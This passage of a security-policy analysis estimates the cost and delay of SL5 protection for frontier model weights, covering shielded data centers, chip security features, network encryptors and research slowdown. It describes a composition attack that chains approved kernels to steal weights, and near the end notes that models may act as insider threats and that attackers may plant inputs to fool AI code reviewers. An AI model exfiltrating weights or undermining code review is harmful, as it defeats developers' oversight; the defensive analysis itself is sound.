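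The draft takes this figure from the National Security Agency's (NSA) *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). In that document, 100 decibels over that range is the requirement for the devices that isolate the power lines, and a separate curve sets the performance of the enclosure. The distinction matters at low frequencies, where thin metal does little to block magnetic fields. A commercial shielded cabinet in ETS-Lindgren's *Test Enclosures 5260 SRE* (2026) reaches 100 decibels against electric fields from 1 to 30 megahertz, but only 10 decibels against a magnetic field at 1 kilohertz, which leaves a tenth of the signal's power. Reaching 100 decibels there too would require a much heavier product. Thiergart and colleagues list the required attenuation among their open questions and may settle for less than the full NSA specification.

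### The company as its own accreditor

The draft is much easier to meet than ICD 705 in one respect, because it makes the company's chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. A developer needs no government sponsor and doesn't wait in an agency's queue. If we remove the sponsor from the invented schedule above and shorten the two approvals to a month each, the building opens after 26 months instead of 32. Self-accreditation may be the only workable arrangement for now, because a company without a government customer has nobody to sponsor it.

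Under the draft, the company loses the independent check. In a government project, the site security manager assembles the evidence and someone else approves it. The draft would let the same person do both while working for a chief executive who has billions of dollars of chips waiting to be installed. The company also loses access to government information about threats and weaknesses. The list of threats that officials use to set requirements for a location is classified Secret, and TEMPEST weaknesses are classified once someone links them to a particular site, so a company's own officer may have to guess at both.

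Self-accreditation also would not let a site hold classified intelligence, so a developer that later wanted to do such work there would have to go through the government process, perhaps after the walls had been closed. (Cloud services are accredited separately, under their own rules.) Thiergart and colleagues ask in an appendix whether self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" and leave the question open.

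### From a room to a gigawatt

A shield works only if it has no gaps, but a data center needs many openings. A one-gigawatt site might have 7,000 racks that draw 120 kilowatts each, roughly what Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell chips draw. Each rack needs at least a power feed, two coolant pipes (one in and one out) and a fiber connection, which makes at least 28,000 openings for the racks alone.

Optical fiber is easy to bring through a shielded wall because glass doesn't conduct and a thin strand fits through a very narrow metal tube. A long enough metal pipe blocks radio waves longer than about 1.7 times its diameter. At 10 gigahertz the waves are 3 centimeters long, so a pipe must be narrower than about 1.75 centimeters to block everything up to that frequency. A cooling main 20 centimeters across lets through everything above roughly 0.9 gigahertz. Engineers can fill the opening with a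 bundle of narrow tubes, but it takes about 130 of them to match the main's cross-section, and water flows less easily through them than through one large pipe.

Power is also difficult to secure. Electrical wires carry signals out as well as current in, so each one needs a filter. NSA requires each filter, before its test, to run at full load for ten hours without its case warming by more than 25 degrees Celsius. Together, the filters at this site would have to carry 840 megawatts, whether they were installed on the racks or on the building's main feeds.

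The shielded cabinets on sale are designed for equipment that draws much less power than an AI rack. The ETS-Lindgren cabinet takes 30 amps at 120 volts, or 3.6 kilowatts, about 3% of the power assumed for the AI rack. A newer 40-unit model from ETS-Lindgren (2026) is cooled by four exhaust fans and has two 16-amp power filters, which would pass about 7 kilowatts at 230 volts. Neither could hold a rack of current AI chips, so a developer would have to commission a new design with liquid cooling and far larger filters, and wait for it to be built.

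Testing grows with the surface of the shield. NSA requires at least one test location for every 180 square feet of surface, and the floor and ceiling count. A SCIF of 75 by 100 feet with a 10-foot ceiling has 18,500 square feet of surface and needs 103 locations. A server hall of 200 by 500 feet that is 30 feet high needs:

242,000 ÷ 180 ≈ 1,344 locations

The specification lists 13 combinations of field type and frequency, so a full test takes about 17,500 measurements. Because the lowest reading counts as the result for the entire enclosure, one bad seal can make a whole hall fail.

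After a hall passes its shielding test, it has to keep meeting the standard. NSA expects an enclosure to hold its rating for five years without major maintenance, even with its doors in regular use. A working data center puts more strain on the shielding, because technicians constantly replace failed chips, cables and power supplies. If they open each of the 7,000 racks once a month, they open about 230 a day, and each rack is unshielded until somebody closes it properly. The technicians also need the right clearance, which adds to staffing costs. When a new chip generation changes the shape or cooling of the racks, the developer may have to replace the shielded cabinets too.

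Developers might therefore prefer to shield whole halls instead of individual racks, or to use one shared power and cooling plant for several Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues leave both points open, asking whether enclaves need isolation at the level of the rack, the room or the building, and how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression. Federal standards don't yet settle these questions. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, covers only the computers and leaves the building, power and cooling to a related initiative.

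### New construction or retrofit

Reusing an existing building can be the quickest way to build an ordinary AI data center. In 2024 xAI said it had its first Memphis cluster running after 122 days, in a former appliance factory. Secure construction seems to reverse this advantage. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), converting an existing SCIF (a secure facility for classified information) to newer standards may cost more than rebuilding it from scratch, because the work changes the walls and internal structure. The firm advises landlords to check the building's age, the time left on the lease, who pays for the work, and whether the tenant must restore the space afterwards. A developer that rents its data centers would face the same questions.

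Full shielding makes a retrofit harder still. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that the standard ICD 705 wall doesn't meet the NSA specification, which requires shielding on all six sides, special doors, filters and treated openings. One of those sides is the floor, which in a working server hall is under the racks, pipes and cable trays, so the owner would have to clear the hall to shield it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that builders include TEMPEST protection from the start of construction as far as they can.

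Retrofitting might still make sense for a bare building shell, or for a government site that already has fences, guards and distance from its neighbors. The feasibility study Nevo proposed would assess whether existing government and commercial sites are suitable for retrofitting.

The rules for secure buildings may change before a developer's building opens. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group, reports that in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield describes a memo of May 4, 2026 that withdrew the compliance planning many contractors had tied to that date. Version 1.5.1 of the technical specifications still applies, but a revision is coming, and accredited buildings will not be exempt from it. A developer that follows ICD 705 voluntarily could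 ignore the revision, but its site would then fall below the government's standard, which would be awkward if it later wanted government work or a government inspection.

### The security premium on one gigawatt

To estimate how much security adds to the price of an AI data center, we use the Stargate program as a baseline. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. We assume that $15 billion of each $50 billion pays for land, buildings, power and cooling, and $35 billion for chips and other computing equipment.

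The Corps' factors allow a rough guess at the premium. For a shielded SCIF of more than 50,000 square feet in a low-to-medium threat area, they add up to 1.40 for construction and 0.90 for security administration, or $581 per square foot in 2012 dollars. If the site has 4 million square feet, the total is $2.3 billion. Doubling that for fourteen years of inflation and for the heavy power and cooling lines gives $4.6 billion, about 30 percent of the $15 billion. The 30 percent depends on the floor area and the doubling, which are both assumptions.

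Now suppose the developer shields only the weight enclaves. The rest of the network still has to be in Red Zones with thick walls, alarms and guarded doors, which we can assume adds 10 percent. The premium depends on how much of the site the enclaves take up:

| Share of the site inside shielded enclaves | Calculation | Premium | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% × $15.0bn | $4.5 billion | 9% |
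| 80% | 30% × $12.0bn + 10% × $3.0bn | $3.9 billion | 7.8% |
| 20% | 30% × $3.0bn + 10% × $12.0bn | $2.1 billion | 4.2% |

Shielding only the enclaves saves more than half of the premium if the enclaves are small, but they may not be. Thiergart and colleagues put training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals inside them, and on a site devoted to one protected model, those tasks are most of what the chips do. A developer would save more by protecting a smaller site. If it needs SL5 for only 100 megawatts, the premium would be about $450 million at the same percentages, though the fixed costs of designing new racks and writing procedures would raise it.

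On these assumptions, security adds fairly little to a very large total cost. Tripling the premium for full shielding would bring it to $13.5 billion, or 27 percent of the total. That is still less than the third of a company's budget that Ladish guessed for SL5 as a whole. The calculation leaves out special chips, guards and slower research.

It also leaves out the cost of delay. If chips worth $35 billion lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $580 million a month. Eight months of delay with the chips already installed would cost $4.7 billion, slightly more than the whole premium for full shielding. A developer can avoid much of this loss by scheduling the chips to arrive after the inspections, or by running less sensitive work on them until the site is accredited. It could also open the site one hall at a time, as long as the security manager can keep builders away from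 the halls already in use.

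## Why does secure hardware have to be ordered years ahead?

A secure building keeps people away from AI chips, but Thiergart and colleagues also want the chips to protect the weights if an attacker takes over the server or gets hold of the hardware. These protections are circuits, which a factory can't add to a finished chip. The draft SL5 standard therefore tells developers to give chip makers their requirements before "tapeout", when the chip maker sends the final design to the factory.

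### From architecture to delivery

The durations in this table are rough assumptions for a large AI chip, not a vendor's figures.

| Step | What happens | Months | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers decide what the chip will contain and how its parts connect | 9 | 9 |
| Design and verification | They turn the plan into circuits and simulate them; the step ends with tapeout | 15 | 24 |
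| First chips | The factory makes a small batch | 4 | 28 |
| Testing and fixes | Engineers test the batch and correct errors, sometimes with a second tapeout | 8 | 36 |
| Volume production | Factories package the chips and build servers, and the developer installs them | 6 | 42 |

In workshop slides on hardware security, Leef (2022) estimated that designing a simple system-on-chip takes 9 to 12 months and costs more than $30 million. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip is much more complex, with 208 billion transistors, so 24 months from the first plan to tapeout seems plausible.

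Even a small change after tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, can delay a chip by months. In August 2024 NVIDIA told investors that it had changed one of the masks used to print Blackwell's circuits onto silicon, to get more working chips from each wafer. Press reports put the delay at about three months. A new security feature would take longer because it changes how the memory, links and firmware work together. The chip maker would probably hold it for the next generation.

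On the assumed schedule, the architecture of a chip that reaches developers in December 2028 was settled in March 2026, the month Thiergart and colleagues published their draft. Even a chip maker that immediately agreed to everything in the draft could not build the features into a chip earlier than the following year's, which would arrive in December 2029, at the end of the Task Force's target window. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

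Buyers may also have to wait after delivery before they can use a chip's security features. NVIDIA announced full production of its H100 chip, from the Hopper generation, in September 2022. The chip had confidential computing hardware, but the firmware and drivers took another 17 months. The version history in Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, dates general access to the feature to February 2024.

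### Five features that belong in the silicon

The other protections depend on a hardware root of trust, a small protected circuit with a secret key that the factory burns into each chip. The chip signs a report of its identity and the firmware it started with, a process called attestation. The developer's key server checks the report and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if everything matches. Anyone who could add the chip's secret key later could also forge one, so the key has to be in the chip when it leaves the factory.

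Memory isolation limits what can be read by the host, the ordinary processor that runs the server and sends work to the AI chip. Normally the host can read much of the AI chip's memory, which is fast and convenient. Under the draft, only the AI chip controls that access. It has to block the host before decrypting incoming data and encrypt any output before restoring access. A hacker with full control of the server would then find only encrypted data.

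Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and the draft requires encryption on the links between them too. The encryption has to keep up with the traffic. NVIDIA gives a bandwidth of 3.6 terabytes per second for the links in its newest platform, Rubin, which is enough to move the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example in about 0.6 seconds. Circuits that encrypt this fast take up space and use power on the chip, so architects have to plan for them from the start.

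Tamper protection covers the places where data can't stay encrypted. A chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so they are readable inside its computing cores. Thiergart and colleagues want the hardware to detect physical tampering, and suggest it could erase the data in response. They also want chip makers to protect the manufacturing process, because someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a hidden way around every other protection. Nevo notes that the US government has declined to share some anti-tamper technology with industry. He wants agencies to license or release what they can, which might shorten this part of the schedule more than a larger budget would.

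Finally, the chip should run only code that carries an approved cryptographic signature. Under the draft, this covers the firmware and each small program (or "kernel") that the host launches. But a hacker who controls the host could still steal the weights using only approved kernels. If one kernel copies a block of memory and another sends results to the user, the hacker could use the first to copy the weights and the second to send the copy out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and stopping it requires checking the order in which kernels run as well as the kernels themselves.

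### What Blackwell and Vera Rubin provide

| Feature in the SL5 draft | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and attestation | Yes, with a key fused in at the factory | Yes |
| Isolation that the AI chip controls | No, it depends on security features in an Intel or AMD host processor | Apparently not, as it still relies on the host processor |
| Encrypted links between chips | Up to 8 chips | 72 chips in one rack |
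| Protection against physical tampering | Outside the commercial threat model | Unclear |
| Signed code and control of its order | Signed firmware, but no defense against composition attacks | Unclear |

The gap that Thiergart and colleagues describe most clearly is the dependence of Blackwell, NVIDIA's GPU (AI chip), on the host processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify that a server needs an Intel processor with Trusted Domain Extensions or an AMD one with Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the server. In the older way of connecting the two chips, the processor and the GPU exchange encrypted data through an unprotected area of memory, and each decrypts what it receives. The newer way encrypts the connection directly. In both cases, a serious flaw in the processor's protections could expose a model on the GPU.

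Outsiders have had trouble checking the rest. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the design together from scattered documents and experiments, because only one component, a driver module, was open source. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a presentation of the work, calls the technology a major step forward but reports that it doesn't always protect metadata. For example, the system encrypts the messages between the driver and the GPU but not the details of the queue that holds them. This leak is small compared with a stolen model, but it matters more at SL5, where attackers may spend years combining small leaks. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

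Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, closes part of the gap. VentureBeat reports that its NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The whole rack works as one protected domain, which covers nine times as many GPUs as on Blackwell. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the rack has since entered production.

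The host problem seems to remain in a milder form. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative credits the rack-wide protection to the confidential computing feature in the Vera processor. NVIDIA makes Vera, so a developer no longer has to trust Intel or AMD as well. But the draft requires protection that holds even when the host is hostile, regardless of which company made the host.

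It isn't clear whether Vera Rubin also resists physical attacks. For the existing technology, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, an online technical explainer, lists opening the chip's package and probing the memory inside as out of scope. Most cloud customers will accept that, since they worry more about a dishonest administrator than about physical attacks. But a state that has recruited a technician could try physical attacks as well.

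Buyers can now get attestation, encrypted memory traffic and encrypted links, so RAND's mid-2024 judgment that confidential computing was not ready for production is out of date for the basic technology. Few customers other than an SL5 developer would pay for the parts that are still missing, so those parts are the least likely to arrive without a specific request.

### What a few percent costs

Confidential computing slows chips down because they have to encrypt and decrypt data. The best recent measurements come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports its tests of the language model Qwen3.5-397B on a server with Blackwell Ultra chips, with and without confidential computing. Across seven loads, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests with prompts of about 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5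 percent.

NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 results reached that. The average loss was 3.9 percent, with 4.9 percent for short prompts and 2.8 percent for long ones. Much of the delay comes from launching work securely, which takes a larger share of the time when each piece of work is small.

The test covered only inference, which means running a finished model. Training may be a different story, because the chips exchange far more data. Suppose that a training step spends 80 percent of its time calculating and 20 percent moving data between chips, and that encryption halves the speed of the links:

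80 + (2 × 20) = 120

Each step takes 20 percent longer, so the cluster does about 17 percent less work in the same time. Encryption built into the links should slow the cluster much less, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-unencrypted performance" for the Vera Rubin rack. However, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills almost 1,400 of these racks, and the traffic between them needs protection too.

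A small percentage of a frontier cluster is a lot of money. A developer can make up for the lost speed by building a slightly larger site, with more chips, power and cooling. For the one-gigawatt site that costs $50 billion, a loss of 3.9 percent means:

$50 billion ÷ (1 − 0.039) − $50 billion ≈ $2.0 billion

| Loss of computing speed | Basis | Cost of making up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | Best result in NVIDIA's test | $0.5 billion |
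| 3.9% | Average of NVIDIA's 14 results | $2.0 billion |
| 7.5% | Worst result in NVIDIA's test | $4.1 billion |
| 17% | Invented training example | $10 billion |

The average loss costs almost half as much as the $4.5 billion estimated earlier for fully shielding the site, and the worst measured loss costs nearly as much as the shielding. Spread over five years, the average loss is about $400 million a year. A developer that only wants the option of SL5 can avoid this loss for now by buying chips that support the mode and leaving it off. The risk is that its software won't have been tuned for the mode when it is needed. NVIDIA's engineers adjusted widely used inference software in several ways to keep the losses low.

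### Network encryptors and the validation queue

Sites on the same SL5 network must encrypt everything they send each other. Thiergart and colleagues require inline network encryptors, which are boxes on the cable at the edge of each site, and want at least two in series from different manufacturers. An attacker who knows a secret flaw in one brand still has to break the other. If a hostile state has a 10 percent chance of being able to break any given brand, and the flaws are independent, it has a 1 percent chance of being able to break both.

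The encryptors are cheap compared with an AI cluster. Linking every pair of five sites directly takes ten links. With two encryptors at each end of every link, that makes 40, which would cost $6 million at an assumed $150,000 each.

Encryptors can be slow to get because each one must contain a cryptographic module that meets Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption products. A Level 3 module must detect when someone opens it and erase its keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends a report to NIST, which reviews it and issues a certificate. In recent years, these reviews have often taken more than a year. NIST also set September 21, 2026 as the end of active status for certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, which gave many vendors a reason to join the queue at about the same time. NIST publishes a list of modules in process, so a developer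 can check a product's status before ordering it.

Assuming the laboratory takes 6 months and the review takes 18, a new encryptor would be certified 24 months after its design was finished. A developer can avoid the wait by buying two models that are already certified, but not if it needs a faster or custom model. Because the draft requires two manufacturers, the developer would have to wait for the slower of two applications. Each certificate also covers only a specific version, so if the manufacturer fixes a flaw, the corrected version may need another review. Until that review is finished, the developer has to choose between the certified version and the safer one.

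Encryptors in series also make the links less reliable. If each encryptor works 99.9 percent of the time and a link stops when any of its four encryptors does, the link works 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6 percent of the time. It would be down about 35 hours a year, compared with 9 for a link with one encryptor. Spare encryptors would help, but they must not let traffic bypass the encryption, and the draft does not settle their design.

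Government contractors can use Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues would prefer them if the government cooperates, and they aren't sure that FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against a top state attacker.

### A vault for weights

RAND's proposed device is modeled on the hardware security modules that guard cryptographic keys, but model weights are much larger than keys. A key takes up at most a few thousand bytes, and one small chip can store it and do all the calculations that need it. A 2-terabyte model doesn't fit on any single chip. Holding its weights takes at least seven Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, and serving many users quickly takes more.

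The vault therefore has to be a whole server or rack, or a group of chips that each protect themselves and trust only each other. Vera Rubin's rack-wide domain resembles the second design and is probably the closest product on the market. Hardware security modules are trustworthy partly because they erase their secrets when someone opens the case, and Vera Rubin does not do this.

A manufacturer could try the first design by putting ordinary GPUs in a sealed, alarmed rack. This avoids waiting for a new chip, but the rack has to be opened for repairs. If 3 percent of GPUs fail each year, a rack of 72 needs about two repairs a year. Either the rack erases the model before each repair and reloads it afterwards, or it has a special mode for technicians, which attackers will study closely. The rack's outer interface also has to be narrow enough that nobody can extract the weights through the model's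 answers.

Ordinary GPUs sell in the millions, but perhaps five companies would buy a vault like this. If developing it cost $500 million, each would have to pay $100 million before buying any units. A company with a $50 billion site can afford that. The main drawback of going first is the risk that the device will fit only last year's chips by the time it is ready.

### One dominant supplier

NVIDIA sells most of the world's AI chips, and its data center business earns tens of billions of dollars a quarter. A feature that delayed a new chip generation by a month could cost NVIDIA more in sales than one developer could offer as compensation. Several developers asking for the same feature would have more influence, as would a large government buyer. A shared standard like the Task Force's could therefore help even before anyone meets it, by giving developers the same features to ask for.

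Thiergart and colleagues want a diverse set of suppliers "where feasible" and other safeguards where the market doesn't allow it. For AI chips, diversity has a drawback that it doesn't have for encryptors. Encryptors sit in series, so an attacker has to break both. If a developer runs the same model on two brands of chip, an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. With a 10 percent chance for each brand, the risk rises:

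1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 percent

A second chip supplier protects the developer against shortages and strengthens its negotiating position, but running each protected model on only one brand would be better for keeping the weights secret. With two brands, the developer would also have to adapt and check its software for both, which is expensive when every piece of code needs review. The brands may also share a factory, since TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips for NVIDIA, AMD and Google.

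Before accepting a delivery, developers have to test whether the security features work on a sample of the chips. This should reveal a feature that fails on every chip, but it is much less likely to catch tampering with only a few. If someone has altered one chip in a thousand and inspectors examine 500, they have a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip. To reach 95 percent, they would have to examine about 3,000. If a thorough inspection destroys the chip and each chip costs $40,000, that would cost $120 million.

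No frontier developer runs its own advanced chip factory, so to meet RAND's SL5 limits on hardware suppliers, a developer must find an extremely reliable outside manufacturer. The US Trusted Foundry program, which vets chip makers for government work, could help with some components, but private companies can use it only as government contractors.

Nevo wants the Commerce Department to map which AI components depend on a single source. He also suggests stockpiling critical components, much as the Strategic Petroleum Reserve stores oil. Unlike oil, AI chips go out of date. A $1 billion chip reserve that lost its value evenly over five years would cost $200 million a year, so stockpiling makes more sense for parts that go out of date more slowly, such as power equipment and encryptors.

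### Checking the code instead of waiting for the chip

A developer can work around one of the missing features. Thiergart and colleagues describe two ways to stop composition attacks. One is to have the chip's firmware verify the sequence of tasks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, does this and also removes the need to trust the host processor. A developer that buys from NVIDIA would need NVIDIA to build this check into its firmware.

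The other way uses "fused" kernels. A model normally runs as a long series of kernel launches, which the host controls. Engineers can combine many of these steps into one large program and verify that it never releases the weights, either alone or together with the other approved programs. They then set up the system to run only approved programs, so a hacker who controls the host has no small pieces to rearrange. This requires no cooperation from the chip maker, and work can start immediately.

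Fusing kernels would take more engineering. Forty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $40 million a year, less than half of what a 1 percent loss of speed costs on the one-gigawatt site. Fused kernels might recover some speed, since NVIDIA found that the overhead of secure launches shrinks when each launch does more work. The savings would depend on whether engineers can fuse the code without giving up other optimizations.

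Fused kernels solve only the composition problem. The developer still needs a new chip for isolation that doesn't depend on the host and for protection against someone who opens its package. Until such chips arrive, the developer has to rely on guards, locked racks and the two-person rule, which leaves the system more vulnerable to insiders.

Verifying code suits inference better than training or research. A company may serve one model with nearly the same code for months, so one verification stays useful for a long time. Training code changes more often, and researchers who study a model's internals may want a new program several times a day. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such checks are feasible for all these uses. A developer could reasonably start with inference and ask chip makers now for the protections that software can't supply.

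## How much do strict controls slow research?

Research code keeps changing because researchers work in a cycle, called a research iteration, in which they have an idea, run an experiment, read the result and change something. Strict controls add waiting to parts of this cycle. No SL5 system exists yet, so any figure for the slowdown has to come from a model, expert judgment, or other fields that work under tight rules.

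### One experiment under two sets of rules

A researcher at an ordinary lab might want to know whether training on a newly published set of chemistry problems would improve her company's best model. She downloads the problems and writes a training script in an interactive notebook connected to the cluster, fixing mistakes as they appear. That evening she starts a fine-tuning run, a short extra round of training, and reads the results the next morning.

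Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, screening is the first delay for a researcher who downloads chemistry problems to train a model. The draft treats all outside data as a possible attack, including text, images, code and configuration files. Automated tools screen the problems in a holding area. If the tools flag something or give no clear result, the data goes into quarantine, where a person may have to review it. The draft recommends stricter thresholds for training data than for less risky material, so even harmless chemistry problems are more likely than most files to be held up.

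The researcher also has to write and debug her script outside the weight enclave, in the wider SL5 network, with a smaller and less sensitive model as a stand-in. The AI developer then tests the script and signs it cryptographically, because the chips in the enclave run only signed code. If she changes a line, she needs a new signature. Finally, two people may have to authorize the run, at least one of them a "custodian" with the highest clearance in the company. The draft lets each developer decide which actions need this double approval, with emphasis on those that involve a protected model.

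The draft sets no time limits for any of these steps, so the durations below are invented.

| Step | Ordinary lab (hours) | Draft SL5 rules (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the data | 1 | 12 |
| Writing and debugging the script | 5 | 7 |
| Testing, review and signature | 0 | 8 |
| Approval by two people | 0 | 3 |
| Training run | 8 | 8 |
| Reading the results | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 40 |

The experiment takes 2.5 times as long. If she repeats it with a different setting but the same data and signed script, she waits only for the approval. The repeat takes 13 hours instead of 10, or 1.3 times as long.

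Mistakes cause much longer delays under the draft rules. Suppose the script crashes after an hour because of a problem that appears only with the large model, and she needs another hour to fix it. She loses two hours in the ordinary lab but 13 under the draft rules, because the corrected script must be reviewed and approved again.

A developer could avoid many of these delays by building one flexible training program, having it signed once, and letting researchers change only its settings. But a more flexible program is harder to verify, because someone has to show that no combination of settings would allow the weights to leak.

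### What the draft leaves outside the enclave

Thiergart and colleagues limit the slowdown by keeping most experiments out of the enclaves. In the wider network, researchers can use lower-risk models and run code that hasn't passed the full human review, as long as the code runs in a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges. A lot of research can be done entirely there. For example, someone with an idea for a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, will normally try it on small models first.

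Researchers in the wider network can also send questions to the protected model and receive its answers. The hardware limit on outgoing data leaves plenty of room for text. At the 1 megabyte per second used in an earlier example, the link carries 250,000 tokens a second, assuming about 4 bytes per token. That is enough for 5,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each.

Studying the model's internals takes much more bandwidth. If each layer of the model represents a token as 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, recording one layer takes 20 kilobytes per token, and the same link carries only 50 tokens a second. That work therefore has to stay inside the enclave, and only summaries can leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, but a researcher who wants to know why the model made a mistake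 may need that reasoning.

Working on the wider network is also less convenient than working in an ordinary office. It has no internet connection, so nobody can search the web or install a new software package from their desk, and the draft bans video calls. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, proposes replacing such services one at a time, which means separate work for each. For example, the lab could download Wikipedia and try buying some employees a separate computer for social media.

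The draft's access rules could slow research more than the missing websites. Every office connected to the SL5 network has to be a Red Zone, which only people with the top clearance may enter without an escort. If 200 researchers lack that clearance and one escort can watch ten of them, the developer needs 20 escorts on every shift. Two authorized people must also be present at all times, so researchers can't work there alone at night. These rules seem better suited to server halls than to offices, and the Task Force may well relax them for rooms that hold no weights.

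### A simple model of the loss

Let *p* be the share of research time that falls under strict controls, and let *k* be the factor by which the controls stretch that time. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + pk, so research proceeds at this fraction of its old speed:

speed = 1 / (1 − p + pk)

If the controls double the time for a fifth of the work, research speed falls to 1 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 83 percent of its original level. If they double it for four fifths, speed falls to 1 / (0.2 + 1.6) = 56 percent. The table also includes the stretch factors from the chemistry example, 1.3 and 2.5, and a severe case.

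| Share of research under controls (p) | k = 1.3 | k = 2 | k = 2.5 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 91% | 87% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 83% | 77% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 67% | 57% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 56% | 45% | 24% |

Making a fifth of the work take five times as long adds as much time as making four fifths of it take twice as long. A developer can therefore tolerate very strict rules inside the enclave if few experiments need to run there.

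The formula assumes that work outside the controls continues at its original speed, which is doubtful without internet access. If the wider network slows that work by 10 percent, research speed for p = 0.2 and k = 2 drops from 83 to 78 percent of its original level.

However, the formula counts every hour of waiting as lost, although a researcher can work on something else while she waits for a signature. In the chemistry example, she spends 8 hours of her own time in the ordinary lab. Under the draft rules she spends 9, plus perhaps 2 on requests and paperwork. If she fills every wait with other useful work, her output falls as if k were about 1.4. But if her next experiment depends on the result of this one, k is still 2.5 for that line of research. Large projects probably fall somewhere in between.

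Small differences in speed grow over time because AI research compounds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. After two years at this pace, a developer would need an eighth of the computing power it needed at the start to reach the same performance. At 83 percent of the pace it would need slightly more than a sixth, and at 56 percent a little under a third. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the estimate describes the whole field and a slower developer can still learn from what others publish.

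### Which share is realistic?

The value of p depends mainly on what a team studies. People who work on training methods can do most of their tests on small models. Fine-tuning specialists often need the newest model, since a technique that helps a small model may not help a large one. Researchers who study a protected model's internals need access to it almost all the time.

Suppose 40 percent of a developer's researchers are in the first group with p = 0.1, 40 percent are in the second with p = 0.6, and 20 percent are in the third with p = 0.8:

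p = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.44

With k = 2, the developer works at 69 percent of its old speed. These shares are guesses, but they suggest that a share of 0.2 is optimistic for a company that does a lot of fine-tuning, and that 0.8 would fit a lab devoted almost entirely to one protected model.

Developers have some control over p because the draft lets them decide which models need SL5 protection. A team could also do its daily work on last year's model and repeat only the promising experiments on the protected one. It might then discard ideas that would have worked only on the stronger model. If last year's model is also dangerous enough to protect, the team has to go back another generation.

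The share of computing time spent inside the enclave can overstate how much strict controls slow research. A single large training run there may occupy most of a developer's chips for months, but it would proceed at almost normal speed because it needs only a few approvals.

### When AI agents do much of the research

AI systems already do much of the coding. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report says AI has made the company's internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

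Faster work makes human approvals relatively more expensive. With p = 0.2 and k = 2, the controls add 0.2 units of waiting to each unit of work. Suppose AI agents do the work *s* times faster but the reviewers and custodians take as long as before. Each unit then takes 1/s + 0.2, compared with 1/s in a lab with the same agents and no controls:

relative speed = (1/s) / (1/s + 0.2) = 1 / (1 + 0.2s)

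| Speed-up from AI agents (s) | Speed relative to a lab without controls, p = 0.2 | Same, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no agents) | 83% | 56% |
| 2 | 71% | 38% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 33% | 11% |

Rules that reduce a developer's speed by a sixth today would reduce it by half once agents made the work five times faster, if the rules still added the same delay. The developer would still move 2.5 times as fast as one with neither agents nor controls, but it could fall behind a competitor that had agents and no controls, which would move five times as fast.

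The draft proposes letting the agents work outside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues name automated AI research as a primary use for the confined machines in the wider network, where a protected model's experiments can run without the full human review. The model stays in the enclave and sends out its code, or only its plans if the code would use too much bandwidth. Less capable models outside can then turn the plans into code. This could make p lower for agents than it is for people today, at least for experiments on small models. The table still applies in full to experiments on the protected model's own weights.

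A developer might also let AI systems review code. That would remove most of the waiting, but according to the draft, attackers may plant inputs designed to fool AI code reviewers, and the models themselves may act as insider threats. Letting a model approve its own code would therefore add little security. It would be safer to have a different model review the code and people check a sample of its decisions, which would still be much faster than having people read everything.

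### How many people may touch the weights?

Some experts told RAND that model weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

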